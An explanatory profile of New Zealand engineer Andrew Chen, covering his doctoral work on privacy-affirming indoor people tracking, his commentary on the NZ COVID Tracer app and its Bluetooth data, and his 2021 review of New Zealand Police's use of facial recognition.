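# Andrew Chen: from a University of Auckland engineering PhD to technology assurance at New Zealand Police

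## Who is Andrew Chen, and what did his doctoral research build?

Dr Andrew Chen is a New Zealand computer systems engineer who specialises in how public bodies use digital technology. He is Chief Advisor: Technology Assurance at New Zealand Police and an honorary research fellow at Koi Tū, a University of Auckland think tank. According to *Dr Andrew Chen*, a profile on Koi Tū's website, he helps police work out how to use new technologies, how not to use them, and why. He is not the well-known American technology investor of the same name.

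Chen liked robotics at high school and went on to study computer systems engineering at the University of Auckland. In the university's *Andrew Chen*, a November 2022 magazine profile, he traced his PhD to a course on the fundamentals of AI that he took in 2014, his last undergraduate year. He completed the doctorate in 2019, according to his author page at The Conversation. His thesis was one of five to win the Vice-Chancellor's prize for the best doctoral theses that year, out of 462 doctorates awarded, according to Koi Tū's *Prize for Best Doctoral Thesis*. He took a part-time research post at Koi Tū as he finished his doctorate, worked with police on an audit of their facial recognition software in 2021, and later moved to his job at New Zealand Police.

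### The thesis and its terms

The thesis, *The Computers Have a Thousand Eyes* (2019), is about video analytics, software that automatically processes camera footage and passes the resulting information to people. Chen criticised most researchers for working on small parts of the problem in isolation. He said they often focused on accuracy and ignored other things a working system needs, such as short computing times and some privacy protection. He set out to build a complete system for tracking people indoors that could run on small embedded computers, and he chose commercial market research as his scenario instead of state surveillance.

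He explained the appeal of that market in a public talk in August 2018, which RNZ's *Andrew Chen on the ethics of video surveillance* (2019) summarised. Supermarket owners want to know which paths shoppers take because shelf layout strongly affects what people buy. They used to station a researcher in the shop with a clipboard, but one researcher cannot watch everybody, and people tend to behave differently when they know they are being watched. A camera network avoids both problems.

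Following a shopper through such a network requires person re-identification, which means deciding whether people in different camera views are the same person, without needing to know who they are. In *Fusing Appearance and Spatio-Temporal Models for Person Re-Identification and Tracking*, Chen, Biglari-Abhari and Wang (2020) described the output as a "local" label, such as person number 6, rather than a "global" identity, such as John Smith.

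Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares measurements of a face with stored facial images to verify or find an identity. Live FRT runs on a video feed as it arrives, usually against a watchlist, and the 2021 review of police use that Chen co-wrote counts delays of seconds or minutes as live. Retrospective FRT runs on images or footage recorded earlier. Re-identification can also be live or retrospective, but it lacks the stored reference image that lets FRT attach a face to a known identity. In *Camera Obscura*, slides for a talk in Auckland, Isaacson (2021) made the same distinction and added that a tracker may well retain data on faces, ears, clothing and gait, as long as it does not look them up.

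### How the tracker works

The system is a chain of modules that a designer can swap out one at a time. The first module, background estimation, picks out whatever has moved in the otherwise static room. Chen developed a new algorithm for this step that clusters neighbouring pixels of similar colour into "superpixels" and compares each cluster with stored samples of the background, which takes less computation than treating every pixel separately. An off-the-shelf detector then searches the changed area for people. The main version used the Deformable Parts Model, which marks eight body parts such as the head, torso and legs.

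For each part, the software counts colours and textures and combines the counts into a feature vector, a list of tens of thousands of numbers. Most of those numbers don't help tell one person from another. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and Chen's earlier experiments had shown that 32 to 64 numbers were enough. A further transformation rescales the data so that different people separate more cleanly. In an offline test with a conventional classifier, that step raised accuracy from around 18% to 98%.

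The system stores one average vector for each person. It measures the distance from a new detection to every average, ranks the candidates by distance, and moves the best match's average slightly towards the new sample to keep up with changes in light and posture. It does not require hundreds of labelled photographs beforehand. In the "one-shot" version, an outside signal such as an access tag marks the arrival of a new person and provides a single labelled sample. In the unsupervised version, the software creates a new label whenever no existing person is a close enough match.

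The software also produces a separate ranking based on position. It takes the midpoint between a person's feet in the image and converts it to a point on a floor plan, using a 3 × 3 matrix calculated when the cameras are installed. These points are noisy because a shift of one pixel can move the estimate by several centimetres. Chen therefore used a Kalman filter for each person, a standard algorithm that tracks position and velocity, predicts the next position, and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The person whose predicted position is nearest to the new detection ranks first.

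The last module fuses the two rankings. For each candidate c it calculates

S(c) = β(c) × ST(c) + (1 − β(c)) × AP(c)

where ST is the scaled distance from the predicted position and AP is the scaled distance in appearance. A score of 0 is a perfect match and a score of 1 or more is an unlikely one, so the lowest S wins. The weight β sets how much position counts. It equals TF / 2φ, where φ is the time since the last detection of that person and TF is a timeout that the designer chooses. When φ reaches TF, position and appearance count equally, and after that appearance takes over, because a prediction gets worse the longer somebody is out of sight. The software also keeps β between limits, for example 0.15 and 0.8, so that neither source of evidence can silence the other.

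In an example with illustrative numbers, a shopper in a red coat, person 6, walks from one camera's view into a second camera's view and passes close to person 9, who wears a grey coat. The second camera detects the red coat at a distance of 0.30 from the predicted position of person 9 and 0.33 from that of person 6, so position alone would give the wrong match. But the ratio of those distances is about 0.91, and the software treats any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as a tie. It therefore cuts β, the weight given to position, to 0.15 for both candidates. The appearance distance is 0.20 for person 6 and 0.70 for person 9. The shopper keeps the label 6 because person 6 has the lower combined score, about 0.22 compared with 0.64 for person 9.

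Conversely, if two people look alike, such as staff in the same uniform, the software relies on position. If they are also standing together, it marks the result as uncertain and doesn't update either person's stored record, so that a wrong guess cannot corrupt later ones.

### Accuracy and speed

Chen and colleagues tested the tracker in a room set up like an office, not in a shop. Four ordinary webcams with overlapping views recorded almost three hours of footage of 19 people. The researchers tried thousands of combinations of settings and reported the best results, as a percentage of detections that received the right label:

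| Evidence used | One-shot | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Appearance only | 51.9% | 48.8% |
| Both fused | 65.7% | 61.6% |

(Elsewhere the same paper gives the unsupervised fused figure as 63.5%.)

Fusion is roughly 13 percentage points more accurate than the better of the two methods alone, but it still gets about one label in three wrong. The figures also leave out people the detector missed. Accuracy depends heavily on tuning. The worst settings in the unsupervised test gave 3.6%, and Chen and colleagues expected that installers would have to find new settings for each new place.

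Position alone did badly, which is somewhat odd because the system was designed on the assumption that position is usually the more reliable guide. The researchers attributed much of the problem to doorways, where a newcomer can easily be given the track of someone who has just left. Unstable detections also caused errors. When the box around a person jumped, the software sometimes registered a new person, and the best unsupervised runs produced 37 identities for 19 people.

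A more serious gap is that the accuracy figures come from footage with only one person in the room at a time. The researchers had also filmed groups of up to four, but nobody had yet labelled that footage with the right answers, so the only evidence for groups is example images. One shows three people correctly separated, and another includes a mistake between two people standing close together. The tests therefore did not measure accuracy in cases like the crossing shoppers in the example above, which fusion was designed to handle.

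Speed was the stronger result. The whole chain ran at about 10 frames per second on a desktop PC without a graphics processor. Person detection took about 65% of the computing time, and classification and fusion took about 10%. A faster detector raised the rate to 22 frames per second, but it lowered unsupervised accuracy by about seven percentage points and missed many more people. Chen and colleagues argued that rival systems with far higher scores depend on training data from the site, which a shop rarely has.

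The thesis seeks further speed gains through a case study in hardware/software co-design, which divides a task between ordinary program code and purpose-built circuits. A University of Auckland student project applied the same idea to the superpixel algorithm, aiming to move it onto chips that combine a processor with reconfigurable circuitry.

### The survey and the privacy design

The thesis also covers how such a system affects the people it films. In *Context is King*, Chen, Biglari-Abhari and Wang (2019) reported an online survey of how people perceive surveillance cameras in different situations. Respondents' opinions varied widely, and their concern about privacy depended heavily on context. If that is right, a designer cannot address privacy with one rule for all cameras. Isaacson's slides list five questions, credited to the thesis, to ask about any particular system: who has access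 to the footage and to data derived from it, whether a person is in the loop, whether the people on camera are identifiable, how the owner will use the data, and whether we trust that owner.

Chen had developed his own technical answer earlier in the project, with Biglari-Abhari and Wang, in *Trusting the Computer in Computer Vision* (2017). They started from the observation that human operators cannot help noticing things. For example, an operator watching a street camera installed to catch criminals may recognise an acquaintance walking into an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting and, without any ill intent, think differently of them afterwards. Blurring faces only partly solves the problem, because clothing, time and place can still identify someone, and a single missed face leaves the video uncensored for a moment. They instead proposed a "privacy-affirming" system in which the computer extracts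 only the information the task requires and no person ever sees the picture.

In their version for a shop, each "smart camera" has its own processor, which subtracts the background, detects people and extracts features. The camera sends only the feature vector, including the person's location, to a central computer. The image stays in the camera's memory, and the software can delete it immediately after processing. The central computer compares the vectors, assigns the labels and draws the tracks, and it is the only part of the system the user deals with. Someone who broke into a camera would find no identities there, because the camera doesn't assign any.

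The 2017 paper was a position paper that described the expected cut in network traffic as significant but gave no figure. As a rough guide, one uncompressed colour frame at the resolution of Chen's test footage is about 6.2 million bytes, while a vector of 64 numbers at four bytes each is 256 bytes. The practical saving would be smaller, because real cameras compress their video and a vector is far longer before the software condenses it. Chen later implemented the design with smart cameras for his thesis, where he discussed its effects on accuracy, speed and the network.

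Chen and colleagues gave designers two questions for deciding whether the approach suits a camera system. They asked whether its purpose requires keeping the raw footage, and whether a human has to interpret it. Counting pedestrians for a town planner requires neither, so the full privacy-affirming design fits. Law enforcement was their example of the opposite case, because courts may want the original footage as evidence. By this test, the strongest safeguard in Chen's doctoral work was a poor fit for much of what police do with cameras. For law enforcement, they wrote, controlling who has permission to view the footage might be the only protection available.

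It also depends on the owner's continued cooperation. The camera still captures a full picture, and only software keeps that picture off the network. An owner who controls the software could change it to save the images or run facial recognition on them. Even the approved output carries some risk, because a shop could match a track to a loyalty card at the checkout and identify person number 6 by name. In his 2018 talk, Chen raised the prospect of supermarkets selling such data to a health insurer or giving police a direct link to the footage.

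Chen conceded in his 2017 paper that no such framework can fully protect people from individuals, companies or states with malicious intentions. Two years later, in *Protecting privacy by blocking the creepy human factor*, written for the Privacy Commissioner's website, Chen (2019) added that owners have little incentive to install the barrier without pressure from regulators or customers.

In *The Dangerous World of Data Analysis*, a Pandemics Reflected podcast interview, Chen called video analytics "a nicer sounding term for surveillance" and recalled growing more uncomfortable with the field as the project went on. After the PhD, he moved to the Faculty of Arts to work on the governance and public policy that his engineering work could not provide.

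## How did he become a public voice on technology policy?

Chen's public role grew out of the pandemic and a part-time fellowship at Koi Tū: The Centre for Informed Futures, a think tank directed by Professor Sir Peter Gluckman. *Andrew Chen and Kristiann Allen*, a contributor page on the New Zealand news site The Spinoff, calls the think tank independent and apolitical. Chen's job was to study digital technology and its effects on society, including ethics and privacy. He worked from Wellington, the capital, where he could easily visit officials.

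Chen was a guest writer at The Spinoff while he was a PhD candidate, with interests in evidence-informed policy, science communication and civics education. He told Pandemics Reflected that after the government released its Covid-19 app in May 2020, he dealt with three to five media queries a week on average, and that journalists initiated nearly all of them.

### The dispute over a quick app

Contact tracers interview an infected person, work out who that person has been near, and ask those contacts to isolate. The work is slow and depends on memory. Early in the pandemic, a modelling paper in *Science* suggested that much faster tracing could suppress the virus, and developers around the world started building phone apps to speed it up. They had very little field evidence to guide them. According to Pandemics Reflected, a later survey found only six earlier studies, all in hospitals or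 similarly limited settings.

Many New Zealand developers offered their apps to the government or to Koi Tū. In *Hard decisions in digital contact tracing*, Chen replied that the government had to choose between options with different drawbacks. Location data from phone companies might cover 90–95% of the population, but with a huge loss of privacy. A voluntary app might reach only 20–30%. If several apps competed without sharing data, each would be less effective.

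In late April, *Covid-19: The tough questions on a digital contact-tracing app* (Chen, 2020) raised more problems that code alone could not solve. About 10–20% of people had no smartphone, and Bluetooth might count neighbours on the other side of an apartment wall as contacts. The government had to decide who could see the data and when to shut the system down. Chen also warned that health officials might ignore the app's data if it did not fit into their manual work, which later proved to be the most important point in the article.

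The developers also had reasonable grounds for complaint. RNZ's *Government's contact tracing app 'insufficient for businesses'* (2020) reported that industry sources thought such a basic app would take two days to build. The ministry launched its app five and a half weeks after developers first approached it. One developer, Alan Chew, had finished his own app by 29 March. He complained that the ministry's secrecy had prevented a single app that met businesses' needs.

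Chen agreed that people could write a working system in an afternoon, so the two sides disagreed mainly about what else a government needed to do. Rhema Vaithianathan, a data researcher at Auckland University of Technology, partly supported each side. She told RNZ that the technology was simple and public attitudes to privacy were complicated, but also that the first version did nothing to speed up contact tracing. The delay had allowed for some privacy protection, but the useful functions were still to come.

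### How the app worked

NZ COVID Tracer began as a diary of the places a user visited. Businesses displayed posters with a QR code, and scanning one saved the place and time on the visitor's phone. SunLive's *NZ COVID Tracer app released* described the alerts planned for June 2020. The ministry would send every phone a list of places and times linked to infected people, and each phone would check the list against its own diary. Contact tracers could send an alert even if the infected person had never used the app, because they could look up the code for any venue mentioned in an interview.

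Bluetooth tracing, which the ministry added in December 2020, recorded nearby phones instead of places. It used a system designed by Apple and Google and worked in five steps:

1. Each phone broadcasts random ID numbers, called keys, and logs the keys of phones close to it.
2. If the owner tests positive, a contact tracer can provide a code.
3. If the owner chooses to enter the code, the phone uploads its keys to a ministry server.
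4. Other phones download those keys and compare them with their own logs.
5. A phone alerts its owner if a match scores above a threshold, which depends mainly on signal strength and duration. In 2021 the threshold was roughly equal to 15 minutes at a distance of two metres.

The ministry never learned who had received a Bluetooth alert. The Bluetooth system kept the raw data on the device that collected it, as did the shop cameras in Chen's thesis.

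### The early link

The ministry planned to launch the app at 6.30am on 20 May 2020. Chen told the University of Auckland magazine that a friend had found it online the day before. He kept quiet at first to avoid spoiling the ministry's plans, then shared the link once somebody else started tweeting about it. "Apparently it crashed the system", he recalled, and that was how the government found out about him. The ministry asked to meet him and, he said, was pleased that someone was interested.

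1News' *Government's official Covid-19 contact tracing app becomes available* (2020) confirms that people could download the app on the evening of 19 May. The ministry told 1News that the app stores had processed it efficiently. The report doesn't mention Chen or a crash, so the evidence for the crash is still his secondhand recollection.

In the week the app launched, Chen told RNZ (2020) that it seemed "pretty safe", citing its privacy assessment, its independent security audits and how little data it stored. But Dave Parry, a computer science professor at Auckland University of Technology, wanted the ministry to publish the source code so that outsiders could test it. The ministry refused at the time, but the code was public by August 2021, when Chen used it to check the Bluetooth thresholds.

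At the peak, people made almost four million QR scans in a day from almost 1.5 million phones, according to the University of Auckland. Bluetooth use peaked at around 2.4 million devices in December 2021. *An evaluation of the population uptake and contact tracer utilisation* (Chambers, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2024), which Chen co-wrote, put that at 61.7% of the population aged 15 and over.

### The missing Bluetooth data

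New Zealand went into lockdown on 17 August 2021 after the Delta variant appeared in the community. Twelve days later, Chen (2021) pointed out in *What's wrong with Bluetooth Tracing?* that no Bluetooth keys had reached the ministry's server since the first day of lockdown, despite 512 cases. About 1.5 million devices had been taking part daily before the lockdown. The Spinoff and the NZ Herald republished the article from his blog.

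He concluded that overworked tracers probably weren't asking for the Bluetooth data, after considering three other explanations. The alert threshold might have been too high for Delta, but phones apply it only after the keys reach the server, so it couldn't explain why the server was empty. Many of the cases were young or Pacific people, who were less likely to use Bluetooth tracing, but that could hardly account for all 500. Tracers might also have seen little point in asking people infected at home, but that explained only some of the cases.

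On the day Chen published, Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General of Health, told a press conference that tracers had not been asking about Bluetooth at the first interview because of the number of cases, and that officials had given them "a nudge". 1News' *Officials resume Bluetooth tracing after two-week pause* (2021) reported that the ministry sent out new keys over the next few days.

Chen later told the University of Auckland magazine that officials had realised something was wrong and "had to fix it". The 2021 record supports the timing, but the fault was in how tracers worked, and the app itself was functioning. Chen was one of several people who raised it. Other technologists had noticed the missing keys, and journalists were questioning the ministry.

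The ministry had given 1News other reasons for the pause, including unreliable Bluetooth signals and low use among infected people. Chen was not satisfied with these reasons, but Parry was more sympathetic and thought tracers did not find the data useful.

The fix achieved little at first. In its *Response to your request for official information* (2021), a letter sent under New Zealand's freedom of information law, the Ministry of Health said that investigators asked every case about Bluetooth, but that fewer than 10 people had uploaded keys by 20 September. The Ministry also reported only one upload code in the whole outbreak, and that upload had failed, which is hard to reconcile with anyone having uploaded keys. In *Technology, contact tracing, and Delta*, Chen (2021) counted six devices providing keys and 11 contacts notified between 17 August and 1 October, from more than a thousand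 cases.

Later data strongly supported his diagnosis. Chambers and colleagues compared two groups of contact tracers during the Delta wave. Public health units, whose staff could use their own judgement, generated a Bluetooth code for 64 of 7,011 cases, or about 0.9%. A call centre whose staff followed a script generated one for 196 of 809, or 24%. The call centre started only in November and handled a different mix of people, but the gap was still about 17-fold after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity. If a quarter of the call centre's cases had usable Bluetooth data, a lack of users cannot explain the public health units' rate of below 1%.

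It is harder to say whether more use would have made much difference to the epidemic. Chambers and colleagues cite an estimate that the app in England and Wales prevented about a million cases in its first year, while Australia's app found almost no contacts that manual tracers had missed. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Chen, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither QR scanning nor Bluetooth was likely to have had a significant impact in New Zealand. An online form introduced in early 2022 did better. At least two-thirds of people who reported a positive test filled it in, typically within two hours, and 111,000 of them uploaded Bluetooth data without a tracer's help.

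### *Shouting Zeros and Ones*

Chen edited *Shouting Zeros and Ones*, an August 2020 collection of essays on digital technology, ethics and policy in New Zealand. In an interview with Jamie Morton of the NZ Herald, he argued that designers build values into technology whether they admit it or not. In his view, a social media company that tries to maximise the time users spend on its platform has decided that this time matters more than their long-term wellbeing.

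He was especially concerned about technology whose effects most people never see, such as the algorithm that the Department of Corrections uses to estimate the risk of reoffending for parole decisions. Often no agency is clearly responsible for such problems, so ministers get little advice about them and may not act until something goes badly wrong. Chen hoped informed readers would raise these problems themselves. He told the University of Auckland magazine that if people keep saying they care how their data is used, governments will be more open about what they allow.

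The contact tracing records tested this idea. In January 2021, Singapore's government confirmed that police could use its tracing data in criminal investigations. Chen (2021), in *Open letter: Data use protections for NZ COVID Tracer*, warned that New Zealand's safeguard was a ministry promise that did not bind other agencies. Police might, for example, get a warrant for a phone and read the app's diary. He asked the government to legally restrict use of the data to contact tracing and to set an end date for collecting it.

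Chris Hipkins, the minister responsible, replied in February that the risk was low but that existing protections were "not complete". In September the government made record-keeping compulsory for most businesses, and Chen fronted a second letter with about 120 signatories. Hipkins dismissed the call for a new law, according to RNZ's *Covid-19 app data protection* (2021). Two months later, Parliament added section 34A to the *COVID-19 Public Health Response Act 2020*, making it an offence punishable by up to six months in prison to use tracing records for most purposes other than contact tracing. The section still allowed the records to be used to enforce Covid rules, which Chen's proposal would have ruled out. It lapsed with the rest of the Act in November 2024.

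The University of Auckland's legal commentary *NZ's "fastest law in the west"* (2021) credited the government with responding to public pressure. Koi Tū linked the change to Chen's letters and his meetings with officials, though it had an obvious interest in doing so. The sequence fits his theory, but the most visible pressure came from academics, lawyers, and Māori and Pacific data groups. The Privacy Commissioner's office had been raising similar issues with the minister for a year. This looks more like successful lobbying by experts than a demand from the wider public.

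### Hidden Humans

Chen worked on Hidden Humans, a one-year University of Auckland project that studied how people contribute to AI systems without knowing it. His colleagues on the project came from business, architecture, music, law and computer science.

Their main example was the Captcha, the test a website uses to check that a visitor is human. In the older version, the visitor types two words. The system checks the first against a known answer. The second has no known answer, so the system records what the visitor types and uses it to train software that reads printed text. Picture versions work the same way, with visitors clicking on traffic lights, and Chen said their combined answers become training data for self-driving cars.

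A Captcha takes only seconds, so nobody expects to be paid for solving one. Chen considered how that time adds up across a whole country, imagining four million adults each solving 50 a year. If each Captcha took 10 seconds and an hour were worth NZ$20 (both figures are illustrative), New Zealanders would supply about 556,000 hours of work, worth around NZ$11 million. Chen described this as an export of labour for which the country gets nothing back, and asked whether a government would then care about it.

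The sum is less persuasive than it looks, because time spent is a poor measure of what the labels are worth, and users get something in return if a Captcha stops bots from buying all the concert tickets. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on the sum. Chen acknowledged that perhaps nobody minds, and the group held workshops to find out.

### Independence and access

Chen said the government never paid him to comment on the app, because he wanted "the freedom to be objective". In his January 2021 letter to Hipkins, he disclosed informal conversations with the ministry but said there was "no financial relationship". The conversations were regular enough that he often learned about new features before the ministry announced them.

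This access helped him answer journalists more quickly and accurately, and let him take problems to decision-makers. It also made him cautious. In August 2021 he wrote that he had thought hard about whether to publish his Bluetooth article, because it might put people off an app he was encouraging them to use. He published it after the ministry had failed for a week to give a clear answer. During the vaccine pass rollout, he asked ministry staff which other academics they were consulting, and they told him he was the only one. This was a burden for him and a weakness for the public, because an adviser who knows the plans in advance is not well placed to be their only outside critic.

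By November 2022 he had a couple of government contracts, which the University of Auckland attributed largely to the way he had communicated during the pandemic. He also worked for Matū, a venture capital group, where he looked for scientific projects with commercial potential and helped select investments. According to a biography at Return On Science, which helps commercialise research, he has sat on the boards of several start-ups.

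Besides his police roles, he joined the foreign ministry's advisory committee on disarmament and arms control and the Data Science Review Board at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment. He told Pandemics Reflected that the review board was meant to examine the riskier algorithms and check whether agencies were following the Algorithm Charter, a set of minimum standards for government. He wanted it to call out failures constructively, without shaming agencies. Officials are probably more willing to show their problems to a board that works this way, though the public may hear less about them.

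During the pandemic, Chen criticised a ministry he was meeting regularly, but that is weaker evidence of how he would treat an agency that was paying him. The closest test is the 2025 review of contact tracing, which the Ministry of Health funded through a research grant. Chen and his co-authors still found that the ministry's QR and Bluetooth tools had probably achieved little. However, they attributed much of this to how rarely contact tracers used the tools, which reflected less badly on the technology Chen had spent two years explaining to the public.

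## What did he tell the police about facial recognition?

In early 2020, New Zealand Police tested facial recognition software from Clearview AI, an American company that had copied about 2.8 billion faces from social media. A user uploads a photograph, and the software returns matching images and their sources. The trial led to an internal police review and then the independent review that Chen co-wrote in 2021.

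### The Clearview trial

RNZ's *Police trialled facial recognition tech without clearance* (2020) revealed the trial in May. Privacy Commissioner John Edwards had not heard of it until RNZ contacted him, and he said Police Commissioner Andrew Coster had not known about it either. According to a ministerial briefing described in RNZ's *Audit reveals new tech tools in police's digital armoury* (2020), police became interested in Clearview only after seeing media coverage of it and receiving an information request about whether they used it.

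Police gave two accounts of the results. Tom Fitzgerald, the national manager of criminal investigations, told RNZ (*Police searched for suspects in unapproved trial of facial recognition tech*, 2020) that staff had run about 150 searches for police volunteers and 30 for persons of interest, with one successful match, for a person whose photo had already appeared in the media. New Zealand Police's internal *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020) reported 133 searches using volunteers and other available images, plus 49 using real case data, with no positive results. The totals are almost the same (180 and 182), so the two accounts probably divide the same searches differently. The reviewers called the test "non-operational", which is hard to reconcile with 49 searches on real cases.

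Some of the wanted people in the test looked Māori or Polynesian to police. Fitzgerald said they were included partly to check whether the software struggled with non-European faces, and that the test "confirmed it didn't work". Chen told RNZ that Clearview drew largely on American sources and could not recognise New Zealanders who were not in its data. The trial could not distinguish between these explanations, because a missing photo and a poor algorithm both produce no match.

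### The internal review and Chen's requests

Coster ordered the internal review in May 2020. The reviewers found close to 20 new technologies that police had tested, trialled or rolled out, and judged their use "reasonably conservative and carefully thought-through". They also found that an internal governance group had approved the Clearview test. The police watchdog, the Independent Police Conduct Authority, noted in *Use of emergent technologies* (2020) that the Police Executive had not approved the test and that nobody had consulted the Privacy Commissioner. The reviewers recommended central control of new technology, a written policy for trials, and a closer look at the ethics of tools already in use.

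In September, Chen used the Official Information Act (OIA), New Zealand's freedom of information law, to request this review and a list of everyone the reviewers had consulted (Chen, 2020, *Report from the assurance review of pilot emergent technologies*). Mike Webb, the police director of assurance, declined to send the report because police planned to publish it within five to six weeks. Webb (2020) named the work groups involved but withheld individuals' names, citing a possible "chilling effect" on staff. Police sent Chen the documents in early November. That same week, they asked a former RNZ reporter to delete the copy of the report he had obtained through his own request, but he refused.

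Chen also asked two ministers for their correspondence about facial recognition since October 2017. The office of the police minister, Stuart Nash, sent him a document in response (*Facial Recognition Technologies*). RNZ reported that Nash had received only one communication on the subject that parliamentary term, the May 2020 briefing about Clearview. The justice minister, Andrew Little, replied that he held nothing. Chen wrote back that he was "slightly perplexed", since Little had commented on the trial in the media. In a further request, *Security and Privacy Reference Group*, Chen asked who sat on an internal group named in the new police policy on trials.

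Nothing in the list of technologies alarmed Chen, but he told RNZ that it lacked critical detail. He also objected that suppliers were naming police as a customer when police had not told the public themselves. Later that month, in *The trialling of new tech by NZ police leaves more questions*, Chen and his Koi Tū colleague Kristiann Allen proposed "red lines" that police would review every five years, such as a pledge not to run facial recognition on live CCTV. If police did not carry out their own reforms, Chen and Allen wanted the government to regulate. They also argued that Parliament needed to update the Search and Surveillance Act 2012, so that police would not have to interpret an old law for much more invasive tools.

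### The 2021 review

In April 2021, Police commissioned Chen and Nessa Lynch, an associate professor of law at Victoria University of Wellington. Chen said in New Zealand Police's *Police engages experts to better understand facial recognition technology* (2021) that they hoped to find a way to support both public safety and privacy. Police published the result that December.

For *Facial Recognition Technology*, Lynch and Chen reviewed the literature, analysed the law and interviewed people in 12 parts of the police, including the High Tech Crime Group and the legal team. They also met two companies that connect police to other people's cameras. Interviewees answered a standard set of questions and later checked the draft for accuracy.

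Lynch and Chen both declared conflicts of interest. Lynch was interim chair of the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group and chaired an advisory group on a queue-counting trial at Wellington Airport. Chen belonged to the Privacy Foundation and sat on Immigration New Zealand's Data Science Review Board. The more obvious difficulty is that police commissioned the work and wrote its terms of reference, which assumed part of the answer by including "dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance". Lynch and Chen reported "unfettered access" to staff and documents, but when they sent police an Official Information Act request about identity checks against other agencies' records, police did not answer in time.

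An outside consultancy, Taylor Fry, had reported that police were not using facial recognition in BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video. But Lynch and Chen found that police could use BriefCam to find faces and had done so to a limited extent.

### Doing old work faster, or doing something new

Much of the review depends on a distinction between speeding up work that people already do and creating new capabilities. An officer can watch hours of CCTV looking for a suspect, and BriefCam only makes this faster. People could in theory watch every camera and write down everyone's movements across a city, but no police force has the staff. Software that did this would give police information they could never have gathered before. Lynch and Chen found that most police uses sped up existing work.

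The line is not very firm, because it depends on what is practical, and faster analysis changes that. The internal reviewers estimated that BriefCam would cut the analysis of three months of footage from six weeks to two hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is 120 times faster. This could make the analysis practical for shoplifting, not only for cases serious enough to justify six weeks of work. Lynch and Chen partly addressed this by suggesting that police consider limiting facial comparison to more harmful crimes.

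They then listed attributes of FRT at four levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples |
|---|---|
| Lower | An officer choosing to unlock a phone by face; comparing two lawfully obtained images; anonymous people-counting |
| Medium | Searching lawfully obtained recordings, with trained staff making the decision; sharing images between agencies; live FRT at one place and time |
| High | Searching a database for an unknown person; using FRT on footage from public places; acting on matches in real time |
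| Unacceptable for now | Tracking individuals and building detailed profiles; letting officers use FRT without controls or audit trails; profiling individuals by mood |

One case can have attributes from more than one risk level. Suppose police investigating a street robbery lawfully obtain a shop's CCTV recording. A specialist takes a still of the unknown robber's face and compares it with stored police photographs. The search has medium-risk attributes because the footage is recorded and lawfully obtained, and a trained person makes the decision. It also has high-risk attributes because the footage shows a public place and the search compares one unknown face with many known ones. It would have another high-risk attribute if prosecutors used the match to identify the robber in court.

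Lynch and Chen did not say how to rate a use that combines higher-risk and lower-risk attributes. They called retrospective FRT medium-risk in one place and "medium-low" in another, and they rated searches of a limited set of formal police images as low-risk with strong safeguards. The cautious approach is to rate a use by its highest-risk attribute, since a trained operator does not make the footage any less public.

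The safeguards matter because the database is large. Police were about to add facial recognition to an image system that could include 1.85 million photographs of about 800,000 offenders. Only specialists could search it, and planned rules would limit the number of results, for example to the top 20. If a search for one robber returned 20 different people, at least 19 of them would have had nothing to do with the crime. Police planned to treat a match as a lead to check against other information, such as fingerprints or DNA.

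Live FRT is harder to assign to a risk category. Lynch and Chen list "isolated" use, which police could switch on and off at a particular place and time, as medium risk if the system collects only necessary data and deletes it straight afterwards. Yet in their first recommendation they call live FRT high-risk and make no exception for isolated use. Police who wanted a single live deployment and critics who opposed it could therefore both quote Lynch and Chen in support.

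### The ten recommendations and the pause

Lynch and Chen recommended that police should:

1. continue to pause any consideration of live FRT
2. review how they collect and keep facial images
3. strengthen ethical checks before adopting technology
4. keep overseeing technology after deployment
5. uphold Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Treaty of Waitangi, in partnership with Māori
6. be more open about FRT, including by writing a policy on it (police have since published one)
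7. issue a policy statement on surveillance in public places
8. set guidelines for using other organisations' systems
9. build a culture of ethical data use among staff
10. keep watch on emerging technologies.

The pause was the most important of these. Lynch and Chen found no evidence that police were using live FRT or formally planning to. Some interviewees could imagine using it to find an armed suspect or spot people with arrest warrants at an event, but the general view was that the risks outweighed the benefits.

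They gave four reasons for a formal pause. There was no strong evidence that live FRT worked well enough to justify its cost, and concerns about accuracy and bias continued. It conflicted with the principle of policing by consent and could damage trust. A public backlash could also spread to ordinary CCTV. Live use is also more dangerous because officers may have to act on an alert at once, without the checks that are possible with a recording. The system also scans the face of everyone who passes the camera, whether or not police have any interest in them.

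Lynch and Chen also warned that using a camera with facial recognition in public without a warrant could count as a search. In *Lorigan v R* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that filming a street with an ordinary camera was not a search, but filming with a night-vision camera was, because it captured what the naked eye could not see. Lynch and Chen reasoned that facial recognition also goes beyond ordinary recording. No New Zealand court had decided the point, and they told police to get a legal opinion before any decision to use live FRT.

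They wanted the pause to last for a minimum period, with a public statement, and they set at least seven conditions for considering deployment:

- a clear purpose that is strictly necessary
- appropriate consultation, particularly with the people most likely to feel the effects
- consideration of less intrusive alternatives
- consideration and mitigation of the effects on Māori, children and young people
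- assured accuracy, particularly with regard to bias and discrimination
- assured oversight and governance
- ways for victims of misuse or errors to appeal and get redress.

Lynch and Chen warned that these conditions "may never all be met contemporaneously". They said that if police could not meet them, the force should consider ruling out live FRT permanently.

The conditions look demanding but contain no numbers. Lynch and Chen did not say what error rate would count as assured accuracy or how much public support would be enough. They recognised the gap and told police to work out "how accurate is accurate enough?" in measurable terms, which left police to set the standard for their own technology.

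### Māori and Pasifika faces

Lynch and Chen searched for studies of how accurately facial recognition works on Māori and Pasifika faces and found none. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had shown that many algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, and that an algorithm's country of origin could make a large difference. A New Zealand government identity service had also reported more missed matches for people with medium skin tones in 2019. Given this indirect evidence, Lynch and Chen considered it logical to expect more errors for Māori and Pasifika people.

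They were specifically concerned about tā moko and moko kauae, traditional Māori facial tattoos. For example, sisters may have the same moko kauae and similar features, which could lead to misidentification. Neither author is Māori, and they wrote that their report could not replace engagement with Māori communities.

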